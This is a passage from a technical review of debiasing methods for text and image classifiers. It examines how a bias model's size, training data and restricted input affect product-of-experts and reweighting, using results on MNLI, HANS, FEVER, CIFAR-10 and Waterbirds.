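
The model gets 97% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 3% of the entailed pairs, so it answers "non-entailment" 97% of the time whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis. Its average accuracy across the two halves is 50%, which is exactly chance. Ordinary BERT, with no debiasing, does better out of distribution. Any drift towards answering "non-entailment" raises accuracy on the non-entailed half, so a rise in that score alone is poor evidence that a main model has learned the genuine signal.

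Sanh and colleagues explain the result by saying that a strong bias model leaves smaller updates for the main model and gives more influence to the few examples that the bias model still gets confidently wrong. This explains why the main model learns little. But it scored 28% on MNLI, where a model that had learned little should score about a third because the three labels are about equally common. The development set has 9,815 pairs, so sampling error is only about half a point. To score that far below chance, the model must have learned something about the labels and be using it backwards.

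The most likely explanation is that the main model had learned the shortcut in reverse. This is an inference that Sanh and colleagues don't make, but the worked example in the previous section shows how it could happen. Once a bias model has captured 90% of the genuine signal, overestimating the shortcut by just over 6% is enough to make the main model answer against the shortcut every time.

The scores also resemble those that He and colleagues got when they deleted every training example their bias model got right. In that experiment, BERT had clearly learned the overlap shortcut in reverse. Breaking down the MNLI answers by word overlap would help to show whether the main model here did the same or learned nothing. A model that had reversed the shortcut should do worst on entailed pairs with high overlap, while one that had learned nothing should do equally badly on all pairs.

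The experiment shows that a frozen bias model of 41 million parameters is far too strong for a main model of 110 million on MNLI. It doesn't show where the limit lies. It also doesn't show that parameter count is the cause, because a larger BERT is also more accurate and more confident, and Sanh and colleagues didn't vary these separately. Clark and colleagues got similarly poor results when they froze their smaller models, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to this setup.

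### When the bias model learns every example

The failure looks different with reweighting, and an experiment on images shows why. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) compared a tiny bias model with one as large as the main model. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a separate classifier for each of the 45 pairs of classes, such as frogs and ships, with 9,000 training images per pair.

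They added a shortcut to 30% of the images in each class. The first version was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The second was a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each class. They then tested the classifiers on images with their own class's shortcut, with no shortcut, and with the other class's shortcut.

The tiny bias model had one convolutional layer with four channels, followed by a classification layer. With no nonlinear step between them, it could only add up weighted pixel values. The main model was ResNet-56, a 56-layer network. Dagaev and colleagues used the usual reweighting formula, then divided each weight by the total for the batch. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a second ResNet-56 as the bias model.

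To check whether the weights picked out the right images, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an image's weight alone whether the image contained the shortcut. With weights from the tiny network, it was right 91.5% of the time for the coloured line and 90.4% for the noise. With weights from the full-size network, it was right about 70% of the time for both, no better than labelling every image shortcut-free, since 70% of the images had no shortcut.

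The reason is memorization. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) also describes this in bias models with more parameters than they need. The tiny network could learn the coloured line but little about frogs, so it was confident mainly on images with the line.

Dividing each weight by the batch total makes the problem worse. Suppose the full-size network is almost certain of 250 images in a batch of 256 and unsure of the other six. If the 250 each get a weight of 0.001 and the six each get 0.5, those six make up 92% of the loss. The main model then trains mostly on a few difficult photographs that have no particular connection to the shortcut.

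After ordinary training, the main model did very well when the shortcut appeared in its usual class and badly when it appeared in the opposite class. Dagaev and colleagues found that weights from the tiny network gave similarly high accuracy on all three test sets. Weights from the full-size network gave lower accuracy on all three. That accuracy was still better than ordinary training's when the shortcut appeared in the opposite class, but worse on the other two test sets.

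In this experiment, the shortcut never pointed to the wrong class in training. Debiasing would fail on MNLI under that condition, because the main model needs counterexamples there. Here, the lack of counterexamples did little harm because 70% of the images had no shortcut, and the main model could learn the genuine signal from those once the other images had less weight. The experiment is therefore a clean test of whether a bias model can find the images with a shortcut, but it is easier than most real datasets.

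### The same bias model can be too strong for an easier task

Dagaev and colleagues also found that reweighting helped less on pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart. They measured the overall benefit as the sum of two changes in the log-odds of the correct class relative to ordinary training, one when the shortcut pointed to the wrong class and one when there was no shortcut. The benefit was almost always positive with the tiny network and often negative with the full-size one. With both networks, it tended to be smaller when ordinary training was more accurate on the images without a shortcut.

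They suggest that on easy pairs, such as frogs and ships, even the tiny network could learn some genuine signal. It would then give low weights to ordinary pictures of frogs and ships, and the main model would lose useful examples. If that is right, the same network can be weak enough for one task and too strong for another, so no parameter count is safe for every task.

Another possible reason is that when the genuine signal is easy to learn, the main model may rely less on the shortcut, which leaves less for debiasing to improve. The overall benefit isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations, because a smaller gain on misleading images and a larger loss on normal ones both reduce it. But the benefit is often negative with the full-size network, which suggests that losing useful examples is at least part of the reason, since having little to fix could only reduce the benefit to zero.

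### Forgotten examples

A strong bias model did much less harm in an experiment that used it only to choose examples for extra training. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three epochs, then for three more at a lower learning rate on only the "forgettable" pairs. A pair was forgettable if another model never classified it correctly during training, or classified it correctly at some point and incorrectly later.

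They compared three models for choosing the pairs: a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order; a BiLSTM, a network that reads each sentence in both directions; and BERT itself. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS after the second stage and, for comparison, after training on the forgettable pairs alone.

| Model that chose the pairs | Parameters | Its MNLI accuracy | Forgettable pairs | HANS after second stage | HANS, forgettable pairs alone |
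|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.56 million | 64.0% | 63,390 | 70.5% | 55.4% |
| BiLSTM | 2 million | 69.6% | 46,740 | 70.4% | 54.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.5% | 17,748 | 68.9% | 37.9% |

Without a second stage, BERT scored 62.9% on HANS. A second stage on 63,390 random pairs raised this to 63.6%, so the choice of pairs matters. The weaker models chose slightly better pairs, but the gap between the bag-of-words model and BERT is only 1.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.4. Pairs chosen by BERT, which is nearly 200 times as large as the bag-of-words model, still gave most of the benefit.

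The three sets also differ in size, which alone could explain the gap. To check this, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues cut the bag-of-words set to 17,748 pairs. They report that it was still significantly better than BERT's own set, but give no score. They compared against BERT's own forgettable pairs only on MNLI, so the evidence is one result on one challenge set.

This is ordinary fine-tuning in two stages, without an ensemble, which probably explains why the strong model did so little harm. BERT had already learned the genuine signal in the first stage, and a few epochs at a low learning rate didn't erase it. The last column shows the results without the first stage. BERT scored 37.9% on HANS when trained only on the 17,748 pairs that it had found hard itself, and 50.8% when trained on the same number of random pairs.

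Always following the overlap rule scores 50% on HANS, and so does always doing the opposite. To score only 37.9%, BERT must have got some real differences between entailed and non-entailed pairs backwards. On its forgettable pairs, BERT's predictions were unreliable even where they drew on the genuine signal, and some of those pairs are probably mislabelled. Training on them alone may have trained it to predict against the genuine signal as well as the shortcut. The bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs didn't have this effect, presumably because that model's predictions drew less on the genuine signal in the first place.

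It is less clear why the weaker models' pairs work better in the second stage. The obvious explanation is that they include more counterexamples to the shortcut. In MNLI as a whole, the average ratio of shared words to all distinct words is 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for non-entailed pairs. Among BERT's forgettable pairs, the two averages are equal. Among the bag-of-words model's forgettable pairs, the average is lower for entailed pairs (0.26) than for non-entailed pairs (0.30).

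When Rajaee and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with complete overlap from the bag-of-words set, the gain on HANS hardly changed. Removing all non-entailed pairs with more than 80% overlap made little difference either. These pairs are the most similar to the difficult half of HANS, so they can't explain the whole gain.

Part of the gain may come from making BERT less likely to predict "entailment" in general. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT can separate entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs to some extent, but only if the threshold for predicting "entailment" is set well above the usual 50%. After the second stage, 50% was the best threshold. Such a shift could happen without training pairs that resemble HANS.

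Rajaee and colleagues also compared the second-stage method with PoE. BERT reached 73.8% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI with the second-stage method and the bag-of-words set, compared with 66.9% and 80.0% for PoE with TinyBERT. On WANLI, a newer set of pairs that GPT-3 wrote and people filtered, PoE did better, reaching 71.6% compared with 59.0% for the second-stage method. Neither method is better on every test set, but a second stage seems safer when the bias model may be too strong.

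### Large bias models in recent work

Memorization is still a problem for newer methods. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) note that bias models tend to memorize, within very few epochs, the examples that contradict a shortcut. They call training such a model reliably an open issue.

Their own solution is to keep the real training images away from the bias model. They train an image generator on the biased dataset and use it to produce 1,000 new images per class. If nearly all the real pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, nearly all the generated ones will too. They then train the bias model on the generated images, freeze it, and use its loss on each real image to set that image's weight. The bias model can't have memorized the real counterexamples, because it wasn't trained on them.

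They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. Only about 240 of the 4,795 training images are counterexamples, few enough for a large network to memorize easily. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 62.6% with ordinary training and 91.6% with their method. Learning from Failure, an earlier method with a similar weighting formula but a bias model that trains on the real images, reached 78.0%. On a set of photographs of people doing six kinds of activity, their method scored 72.8% and Learning from Failure scored 63.0%.

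The bias model in these experiments was useful despite its size. It was DenseNet-121, a standard full-size image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Learning from Failure also trains its two models together and uses a different loss for the bias model. Still, the result suggests that much of the harm from a large bias model comes from memorizing counterexamples, and that this can be prevented without making the model small.

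A strong enough bias model could still learn to recognize the bird from generated images, because they show a bird as well as a background. This matters less on Waterbirds, where the background is easy to learn and present in every picture, than it would on a dataset where most examples have no shortcut.

Such datasets may be the norm. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured what share of a dataset's examples have a feature clearly tied to one label. The share was 100% in the standard test sets for debiasing, but only 8% in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs in which pictures of skateboards mostly show men. They found that existing methods with a bias model depend on the shortcut being common and fail when it is rare.

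A likely reason is that when the shortcut is rare, most examples give the bias model little to learn except the genuine signal. A bias model strong enough to learn that signal will do so, and the main model will lose it. Dagaev and colleagues' tiny network coped with a shortcut in 30% of the images because it couldn't learn much from the other 70%. The rarer the shortcut, the more the method depends on the bias model being unable to learn the task. Kuang and colleagues propose destroying the features that define the correct label in the bias model's training data, so that even a strong model has only the shortcut left to learn. They report that this improved existing methods on images and text, whether the shortcut was common or rare.

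## What happens when the bias model is too weak for the shortcut

As the worked example with two features showed, a bias model that captures too little of a shortcut leaves the main model's answers unchanged. How large the bias model has to be should depend on the shortcut. A classifier only has to detect one word in the hypothesis to use negation, but it has to compare two sentences to use word overlap.

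Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* that researchers should choose the bias model's size separately for each shortcut. They point out that earlier methods used one fixed low-capacity model and assumed it would capture any shortcut in the data. But a model large enough for one shortcut may miss another, and an oversized model also learns useful features, which PoE then removes from the main model.

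### Some shortcuts are harder to learn than others

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, measured how easy different shortcuts are to learn. They trained a model on a small part of a dataset, recorded how many more bits of information it needed to get the answers in the next part right, added that part to the training data, and repeated this until they had used the whole dataset. The total number of bits was smaller for easier shortcuts.

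On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, BERT needed 0.52 ± 0.34 kilobits when the shortcut was a single word that correlates with the label ("and"). It needed 4.16 ± 0.55 kilobits, about eight times as much, when the shortcut was word overlap with the passage and question. The gap was smaller on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, where BERT needed 0.33 kilobits for the single word and 0.55 for word overlap.

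The order in which a model learns two shortcuts can differ from this ranking. The models relied more on overlap early in training and more on the single word later. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pre-trained language models can compare words from the start, while a link between one word and a label takes hundreds of training steps to detect. Rajaee and colleagues found something similar with MNLI-style pairs. BERT favoured neither label before fine-tuning, but a few training examples were enough to make it favour "entailment". A bias model that is weak because it trained briefly may therefore learn different shortcuts from one that is weak because it is small.

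How hard a shortcut is to learn also depends on the model. On SQuAD, the easiest shortcut for BERT was looking for the answer in the first sentence (4.65 kilobits, compared with 4.94 for picking the sentence most similar to the question). For RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but different pre-training, the order was reversed (4.22 for the first sentence and 3.73 for the most similar one). This fits an earlier result, described in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), that how much a model uses a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract after pre-training, as well as on the evidence in the fine-tuning data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) similarly distinguishes how predictive a feature is from how available it is, and finds that image models can rely on available features more than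 their predictive value justifies.

A shortcut can also be nearly as hard to learn as the genuine signal. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial datasets with adjustable difficulty for both. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The genuine signal is a function of some positions and always gives the label, while the shortcut is a function of other positions and agrees with the label most of the time. In one version, both are "staircase" functions, which a network can learn step by step because each added position builds on the earlier ones. When the shortcut used 7 positions and the genuine signal used 14, the network learned both at the same time.

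Qiu and colleagues show that debiasing methods that rely on the network learning the shortcut first can fail completely when it learns the task first. They varied training time, not the size of a bias model, but size could cause the same problem. If every model large enough to learn the shortcut also learns the task, no bias model of any size will learn the shortcut alone.

Theory from 2026 hasn't settled how often this happens. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training favours the shortcut in a setting where it is simpler than the genuine signal, but describes the general effect of relative complexity as still unclear. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the shortcut faster early in training if it is strong enough relative to the genuine signal. Researchers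 have to check whether the shortcut in each real dataset meets that condition.

### Choosing a size for each shortcut

For each shortcut, Zhao and colleagues collect the training examples that have it and train bias models of several sizes on those examples only. They then combine each bias model with BERT-base by PoE. They test each main model on a challenge set of examples that have the shortcut but not the label it usually indicates, and keep the bias model whose main model scores highest. The procedure requires knowing the shortcut and having labelled counterexamples to it.

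The bias models were five versions of BERT, from BERT-tiny (4 million parameters) to BERT-base (110 million, the same as the main model), and a simpler model from earlier work. For MNLI, the simpler model was logistic regression on hand-picked features.

The experiments tested three shortcuts on MNLI. "Overlap" means that every hypothesis word appears in the premise, "subsequence" means that the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, and "negation" means that the hypothesis contains a negation word. The table gives the main model's accuracy on each challenge set, with standard deviations over three runs. The second column gives the main model's ordinary MNLI accuracy in the overlap experiment.

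| Bias model | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 28.6 ± 5.5 | 14.4 ± 4.4 | 77.2 ± 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | 83.5 ± 0.1 | 38.9 ± 1.8 | 26.5 ± 2.9 | 77.7 ± 1.0 |
| BERT-tiny | 80.0 ± 0.8 | 45.3 ± 3.2 | 29.5 ± 3.9 | 77.1 ± 0.8 |
| BERT-mini | 80.7 ± 0.1 | 43.0 ± 3.8 | 33.8 ± 4.2 | 75.2 ± 1.1 |
| BERT-small | 82.0 ± 0.4 | 40.7 ± 1.7 | 30.7 ± 7.6 | 73.3 ± 0.2 |
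| BERT-medium | 82.0 ± 0.3 | 36.8 ± 0.9 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 72.4 ± 1.4 |
| BERT-base | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 37.8 ± 5.2 | 29.9 ± 5.2 | 60.8 ± 2.9 |

The best bias model is BERT-tiny for overlap, BERT-mini for subsequences and logistic regression for negation. These results fit the idea that overlap takes more capacity to learn than negation, but the standard deviations are large, and the effect of size is beyond reasonable doubt only for negation. If all five BERT sizes were equally good, chance alone would produce a spread as large as the one for subsequences more than half the time, and a spread as large as the one for overlap about one time in twenty.

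The main evidence on MNLI that a bias model can be too weak is the gain from replacing logistic regression with BERT-tiny. On overlap the gain is 6.4 points, which is also borderline with three runs. The difference between the two models isn't purely one of capacity, because logistic regression gets a few precomputed features and BERT-tiny reads the sentences themselves. A classifier that gets "all hypothesis words are in the premise" as an input can easily represent the overlap shortcut.

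### Why large bias models hurt on negation

The clearest effect in the paper comes from a bias model that is too strong. With BERT-base as the bias model, accuracy on the negation challenge set was 16 points lower than with no debiasing.

Debiasing had little room to improve results on negation, because BERT already got 77.2% of the negation counterexamples right without it, compared with 28.6% of the overlap counterexamples. The best bias model raised the negation score by only half a point, which is within the noise.

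In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish features that have nothing to do with the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation. A negation word doesn't determine the label by itself, but a reader has to take it into account to label the example correctly. A small bias model might learn only that negation usually means contradiction. A large one can also learn how the negation relates to the premise, and PoE then keeps the main model from learning that too.

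The number of examples probably matters too. Counterexamples to the negation shortcut are several times as common in MNLI as counterexamples to the overlap rule, so a large bias model has far more examples to learn the genuine signal from on negated pairs. The main model trained with it still scored 83.6% on MNLI overall, perhaps because most hypotheses contain no negation.

### Why MNLI accuracy recovers as the bias model grows

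In the overlap experiment, the main model's MNLI accuracy rises from 80.0% with BERT-tiny as the bias model to 82.7% with BERT-base. Sanh and colleagues saw the opposite, with accuracy falling to 28% when the bias model had 41 million parameters. BERT-medium is the same size, but MNLI accuracy with it was 82.0%.

The most likely reason is the bias model's training data. Sanh and colleagues trained theirs on all of MNLI, so a larger one learned more of the task, while Zhao and colleagues trained theirs only on examples with the shortcut. Zhao and colleagues don't give the size of these sets, but McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419 pairs in MNLI in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise, about 0.6% of the dataset. Even a large model can't learn much about inference in general from so few pairs, most of which have the same label, so a bias model with many parameters isn't necessarily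 too strong.

This explains why there was no collapse, but not why the smallest BERT did the most damage. The small models may have learned little more than to answer "entailment". Of the 2,419 pairs, 89% are entailments, so a bias model could do well on them by always giving "entailment" a probability of 89%. If Zhao and colleagues then applied it to all of MNLI, PoE would subtract log-odds of 2.1 from "entailment" on every pair, with or without overlap. A pair that is 80% likely to be an entailment would get a probability of only 33%. Ordinary accuracy would fall, and accuracy on the challenge set, which contains no entailments, would rise even if the main model had learned nothing new about overlap.

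Clark and colleagues guarded against this in 2019 by training their bias model on the full dataset, weighted so that entailments and non-entailments counted equally. Zhao and colleagues don't mention a similar correction. It is also unclear whether they used the bias model's output on every training example or only on those with the shortcut. The drop of almost four points with BERT-tiny suggests they used it on every example, since changing the loss on 0.6% of the data would be unlikely to cause such a large drop.

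A larger bias model could tell more of the pairs apart, for instance by detecting negations that appear only in the premise, or it could memorize the counterexamples. Either way, it would classify the counterexamples correctly with high confidence, so the main model would get almost no gradient from the examples that train it not to rely on overlap. This would explain why MNLI accuracy rises and the challenge score falls as the bias model grows, both moving back towards the scores of ordinary BERT. A simple test of this explanation would be to measure the bias models' average prediction on pairs without overlap.

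The recovery is less regular for the other shortcuts. In the negation experiment, MNLI accuracy fell from 82.9% with BERT-tiny to 80.3% with BERT-medium, then rose to 83.6% with BERT-base. In the subsequence experiment, it stayed between 79.5% and 81.5% with no clear trend. The MNLI scores printed for logistic regression and for no bias model in these two experiments can't be used for comparison. They match the paper's FEVER results to two decimal places, including the standard deviations, so they were almost certainly copied by mistake.

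### Claims and evidence in FEVER

For FEVER, Zhao and colleagues tested two shortcuts, predicting the label from the claim alone or from the evidence alone. The simpler bias model was a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. The table gives the main model's accuracy on the ordinary development set and on the challenge set for each shortcut.

| Bias model | Claim-only: FEVER | Claim-only: challenge | Evidence-only: FEVER | Evidence-only: challenge |
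|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 ± 0.1 | 82.5 ± 0.5 | 86.1 ± 0.1 | 88.1 ± 0.8 |
| Perceptron | 90.3 ± 0.4 | 87.8 ± 0.2 | 92.5 ± 0.1 | 94.2 ± 1.2 |
| BERT-tiny | 86.9 ± 0.5 | 86.9 ± 0.8 | 93.4 ± 0.3 | 96.0 ± 1.4 |
| BERT-mini | 83.6 ± 0.6 | 86.8 ± 0.6 | 93.1 ± 0.2 | 95.0 ± 1.2 |
| BERT-small | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.1 | 92.7 ± 0.1 | 94.4 ± 0.8 |
| BERT-medium | 83.8 ± 0.4 | 87.2 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 0.1 | 94.4 ± 2.1 |
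| BERT-base | 86.2 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 0.9 | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 93.9 ± 0.9 |

For the claim-only shortcut, the largest bias model did best, two points ahead of the perceptron. Run-to-run variation is small here, so the lead is probably real. This appears to be the best evidence that a small bias model can miss part of a shortcut.

But the way Zhao and colleagues built the challenge set may favour BERT-base. No simple rule identifies claims that give away the label, so they fine-tuned a BERT-base model on FEVER and had it predict labels from the claims alone. The training pairs it got right became the bias model's training data, and the development pairs it got wrong became the challenge set. A BERT-base bias model trained on those pairs is likely to repeat the mistakes of the BERT-base model that selected them. The main model then gets its largest updates on the kind of pair that the challenge set contains.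 A perceptron would make somewhat different mistakes, and might have scored higher than BERT-base if a perceptron had done the filtering. Repeating the experiment with a different filter would show how much of the two points is due to the choice of filter.

The evidence-only results are weak evidence about how large the bias model should be. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many pairs the challenge set has, but every mean and standard deviation in that column is consistent with 126. If it has 126, BERT-tiny's lead over the perceptron is about two pairs per run, and its lead over BERT-base is fewer than three. It's also doubtful that BERT had a harmful evidence-only shortcut to remove, since without debiasing it did better on the challenge set (88.1%) than on FEVER as a whole (86.1%).

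Zhao and colleagues also found that debiasing raised accuracy on the ordinary development set by up to seven points, which they don't explain. The rise is odd because the main model is supposed to stop using a feature that helps on that set. By contrast, when Sanh and colleagues used PoE with TinyBERT on FEVER, development accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. Until the rise is explained, it is hard to know how much of the gain on the challenge sets comes from avoiding shortcuts.

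### Combining the selected bias models

Zhao and colleagues then combined the best bias models for each dataset by adding a weighted mix of their logits to the main model's. They tested this method on FEVER-Symmetric and HANS, which is a fairer test because they hadn't used those sets to choose the sizes. They compared the method with PoE using a single simple bias model (the perceptron or logistic regression), with reweighting, and with self-distillation, the method of *Mind the Trade-off*. In self-distillation, the main model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities, which are first evened out on examples that the bias model gets confidently right.

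| Method | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 86.1 ± 0.1 | 58.3 ± 2.2 | 65.3 ± 0.8 | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 63.1 ± 3.1 |
| PoE, simple bias model | 86.3 ± 0.1 | 59.9 ± 0.8 | 64.9 ± 1.3 | 83.5 ± 0.1 | 67.1 ± 1.3 |
| Reweighting | 85.2 ± 0.4 | 58.9 ± 1.1 | 64.8 ± 0.6 | 83.9 ± 0.1 | 65.1 ± 2.8 |
| Self-distillation | 85.1 ± 0.4 | 55.7 ± 0.6 | 62.6 ± 0.5 | 84.7 ± 0.3 | 70.5 ± 0.6 |
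| PoE, selected bias models | 93.3 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 2.0 | 73.5 ± 1.7 | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 70.6 ± 1.1 |

The gain on FEVER-Symmetric is 8 to 11 points over no debiasing, far more than the variation between runs. The cause is less clear because the combined method differs from PoE with a single perceptron in three ways. It changed the size of the bias model, added an evidence-only shortcut and trained the bias models only on selected examples. The last change may matter a great deal, since a claim-only perceptron trained on selected examples gave 90.3% on FEVER, compared with 86.3% for the standard perceptron. Running the combined method with two perceptrons would have isolated the effect of size, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

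The combined method only ties with self-distillation on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy is 3.3 points lower than self-distillation's and 2.3 points lower than with no debiasing.

The appendix also gives HANS scores for one shortcut at a time. Using only the overlap bias model raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.4%, and using only the subsequence bias model raised it to 63.7%. Using logistic regression as the bias model gave 67.1%, although it did worse than BERT-tiny on the overlap challenge set. The 65.4% probably comes from BERT-tiny, and if so, the selected bias model worked no better on HANS than logistic regression.

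A shift towards predicting "non-entailment" could explain this, because the challenge set contains only non-entailed pairs, while half of HANS is entailed. In Rajaee and colleagues' PoE experiment with TinyBERT, BERT's accuracy rose from 29.3% to 62.2% on the non-entailed half of HANS but fell from 98.5% to 71.6% on the entailed half. Zhao and colleagues report only the overall HANS score, which doesn't show whether the same happened in their experiment. Adding entailed pairs with full overlap to the challenge set would make the selection less likely to favour models with this shift.

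Using only a negation bias model lowered HANS accuracy to 59.9%, a drop of about one standard deviation of ordinary BERT's score. HANS has no negated hypotheses, and Zhao and colleagues take the drop as a sign that removing a shortcut can hurt accuracy on test data that doesn't contain it. But HANS scores also vary widely between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, and accuracy on MNLI always fell between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. With three runs for each bias model, differences of a few points on HANS or similar challenge sets can't reliably show which size is best.

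## Restricting what the bias model sees instead of its size

Choosing a size for each shortcut takes many training runs, and the results are noisy. Instead, the bias model can be large but receive only the part of the input that contains the shortcut. A hypothesis-only model for entailment doesn't receive the premise, so it can't learn whether the premise supports the hypothesis, however many parameters it has. The claim-only results of Zhao and colleagues on FEVER suggest that such a model can be as large as the main model and still be useful.

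Call the visible part of the input $v$ and the hidden part $u$. With two classes, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds as follows, without assuming that the two parts are independent:

$$\log\frac{P(1 \mid u,v)}{P(0 \mid u,v)} = \log\frac{P(1 \mid v)}{P(0 \mid v)} + \log\frac{P(u \mid v,1)}{P(u \mid v,0)}$$

The first term on the right is what an ideal bias model learns from $v$ alone. The second term is how much the hidden part changes the log-odds, and PoE leaves this term for the main model. As a bias model that reads the whole input gets stronger, it approaches the full log-odds and leaves nothing for the main model to learn. A bias model that reads only $v$ approaches just the first term, unless it memorizes its training examples, which is possible because most hypotheses in MNLI occur only once.

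Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is outside", and the word "nobody" alone makes the odds of contradiction 9 to 1. If the premise is "Two men are walking in the park", the full odds might be 99 to 1, which leaves odds of 11 to 1 for the main model. If the premise is "The whole town stayed indoors", the full odds might be 1 to 99, which leaves 1 to 891, so the main model gives the right answer for both premises.

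The part of the input that the bias model sees can also carry genuine signal. Almost any premise about people entails the hypothesis "Someone is doing something", so a good classifier should lean towards "entailment" based on that hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only model learns this too, and PoE subtracts it along with the shortcut.

### The cost to the main model

He et al. compared a full-size BERT that reads only the hypothesis with two much simpler bias models that use both sentences. The table gives accuracy on SNLI for each bias model and for two main models trained with it.

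| Bias model | Its own accuracy | BERT | Decomposable Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.8% | 85.3% |
| Hypothesis-only BERT | 61.8% | 89.8% | 83.9% |
| Hand-picked features | 76.7% | 86.5% | 75.0% |
| Both sentences, no word order | 81.2% | 84.7% | 62.6% |

The largest bias model lowered the main model's accuracy the least. The loss grew with the bias model's own accuracy, which depended more on its input than on its size. On MNLI, debiasing with the hypothesis-only model lowered BERT's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

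He and colleagues also measured how much genuine signal a hypothesis-only model captures. They put the name of a label, followed by "and", at the start of each SNLI hypothesis. In training, this label was correct with a probability that they varied, and random otherwise. In testing, it was always random. When the probability was 90%, a model trained the ordinary way lost about 20 points of accuracy. PoE with a hypothesis-only bias model lost no more than about five points at any probability they tested.

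An ideal bias model would read only the prefix. With PoE, using such a model amounts to removing the training examples in which the prefix reveals the label, and He and colleagues found that this gave higher accuracy than using the hypothesis-only model. They attribute the gap to genuine features that the hypothesis-only model had learned from the rest of the sentence. A bias model that sees less of the input beyond the shortcut leaves more of these features for the main model to learn.

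A bias model can also waste examples that the main model would have learned from properly. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) looks at examples that an ordinary BERT and a bias model both classify correctly. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the correct label's logit changes, to measure how much each model relies on that word. In one MNLI example, the bias model relies mostly on "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT also uses "worked" in the premise.

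The two models relied on clearly different words in 32.0% of these MNLI examples when the bias model was a full-size hypothesis-only BERT, and in 32.4% when it was TinyBERT with both sentences. On FEVER, the share was about a third for a claim-only BERT and close to half for TinyBERT. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data. By this measure, restricting the bias model's input instead of its size wastes less data on FEVER but about the same amount on MNLI.

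The comparison with hypothesis-only models probably understates the difference, because it counts only words in the hypothesis and leaves out BERT's use of the premise. But as Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out, BERT may have relied on a different shortcut in some of these examples, so not all of them are wasted.

### The shortcuts that a hypothesis-only model misses

Word overlap is a relation between the two sentences, so it belongs to the second term of the equation above, and PoE with a hypothesis-only bias model leaves it for the main model to learn. In 2020, Clark and colleagues trained a main model with a frozen hypothesis-only model and got 62.2% on HANS, about the same as ordinary BERT. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues saw a small drop.

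He and colleagues got more mixed results. With the hypothesis-only bias model, BERT's F1 score on non-entailed HANS pairs with rearranged words rose from 7.8 to 79.8, higher than the 70.9 it reached with hand-picked overlap features. The hand-picked features did better on the other two types of pair, and on all three types with both of the other main models, which had no language-model pre-training. He and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs, and BERT's accuracy on pairs with rearranged words varies enormously from one run to the next, so the 79.8 may be partly luck.

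A more direct check is to test the bias model itself on the challenge set. A bias model that has learned the overlap shortcut should fail on non-entailed pairs. The classifier with hand-picked features had an F1 score of 0 on all three types. The hypothesis-only model scored 44.4, 44.3 and 16.7, so it had not learned the shortcut.

Hiding the premise doesn't stop a bias model from being overconfident either. Clark and colleagues trained a main model with a hypothesis-only bias model, and it scored 79.8% on MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but only 76.9% on an ordinary development set. Ordinary BERT does worse on such pairs: Sanh and colleagues report 76.7% on them and 84.9% on ordinary ones. A model that simply ignored the shortcut should not score higher on the hard pairs, so the main model had probably learned to avoid the label that the hypothesis alone suggests,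 a mild form of the reversal described earlier.

If a dataset has several shortcuts, researchers can use several restricted bias models. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply the main model's probabilities by those of every bias model. They train the bias models separately so that none learns how the different sets of features relate to each other. But if two bias models learn the same shortcut perfectly, PoE subtracts it twice, which would reverse the shortcut in the worked example with two features.

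### Showing the bias model only a few words

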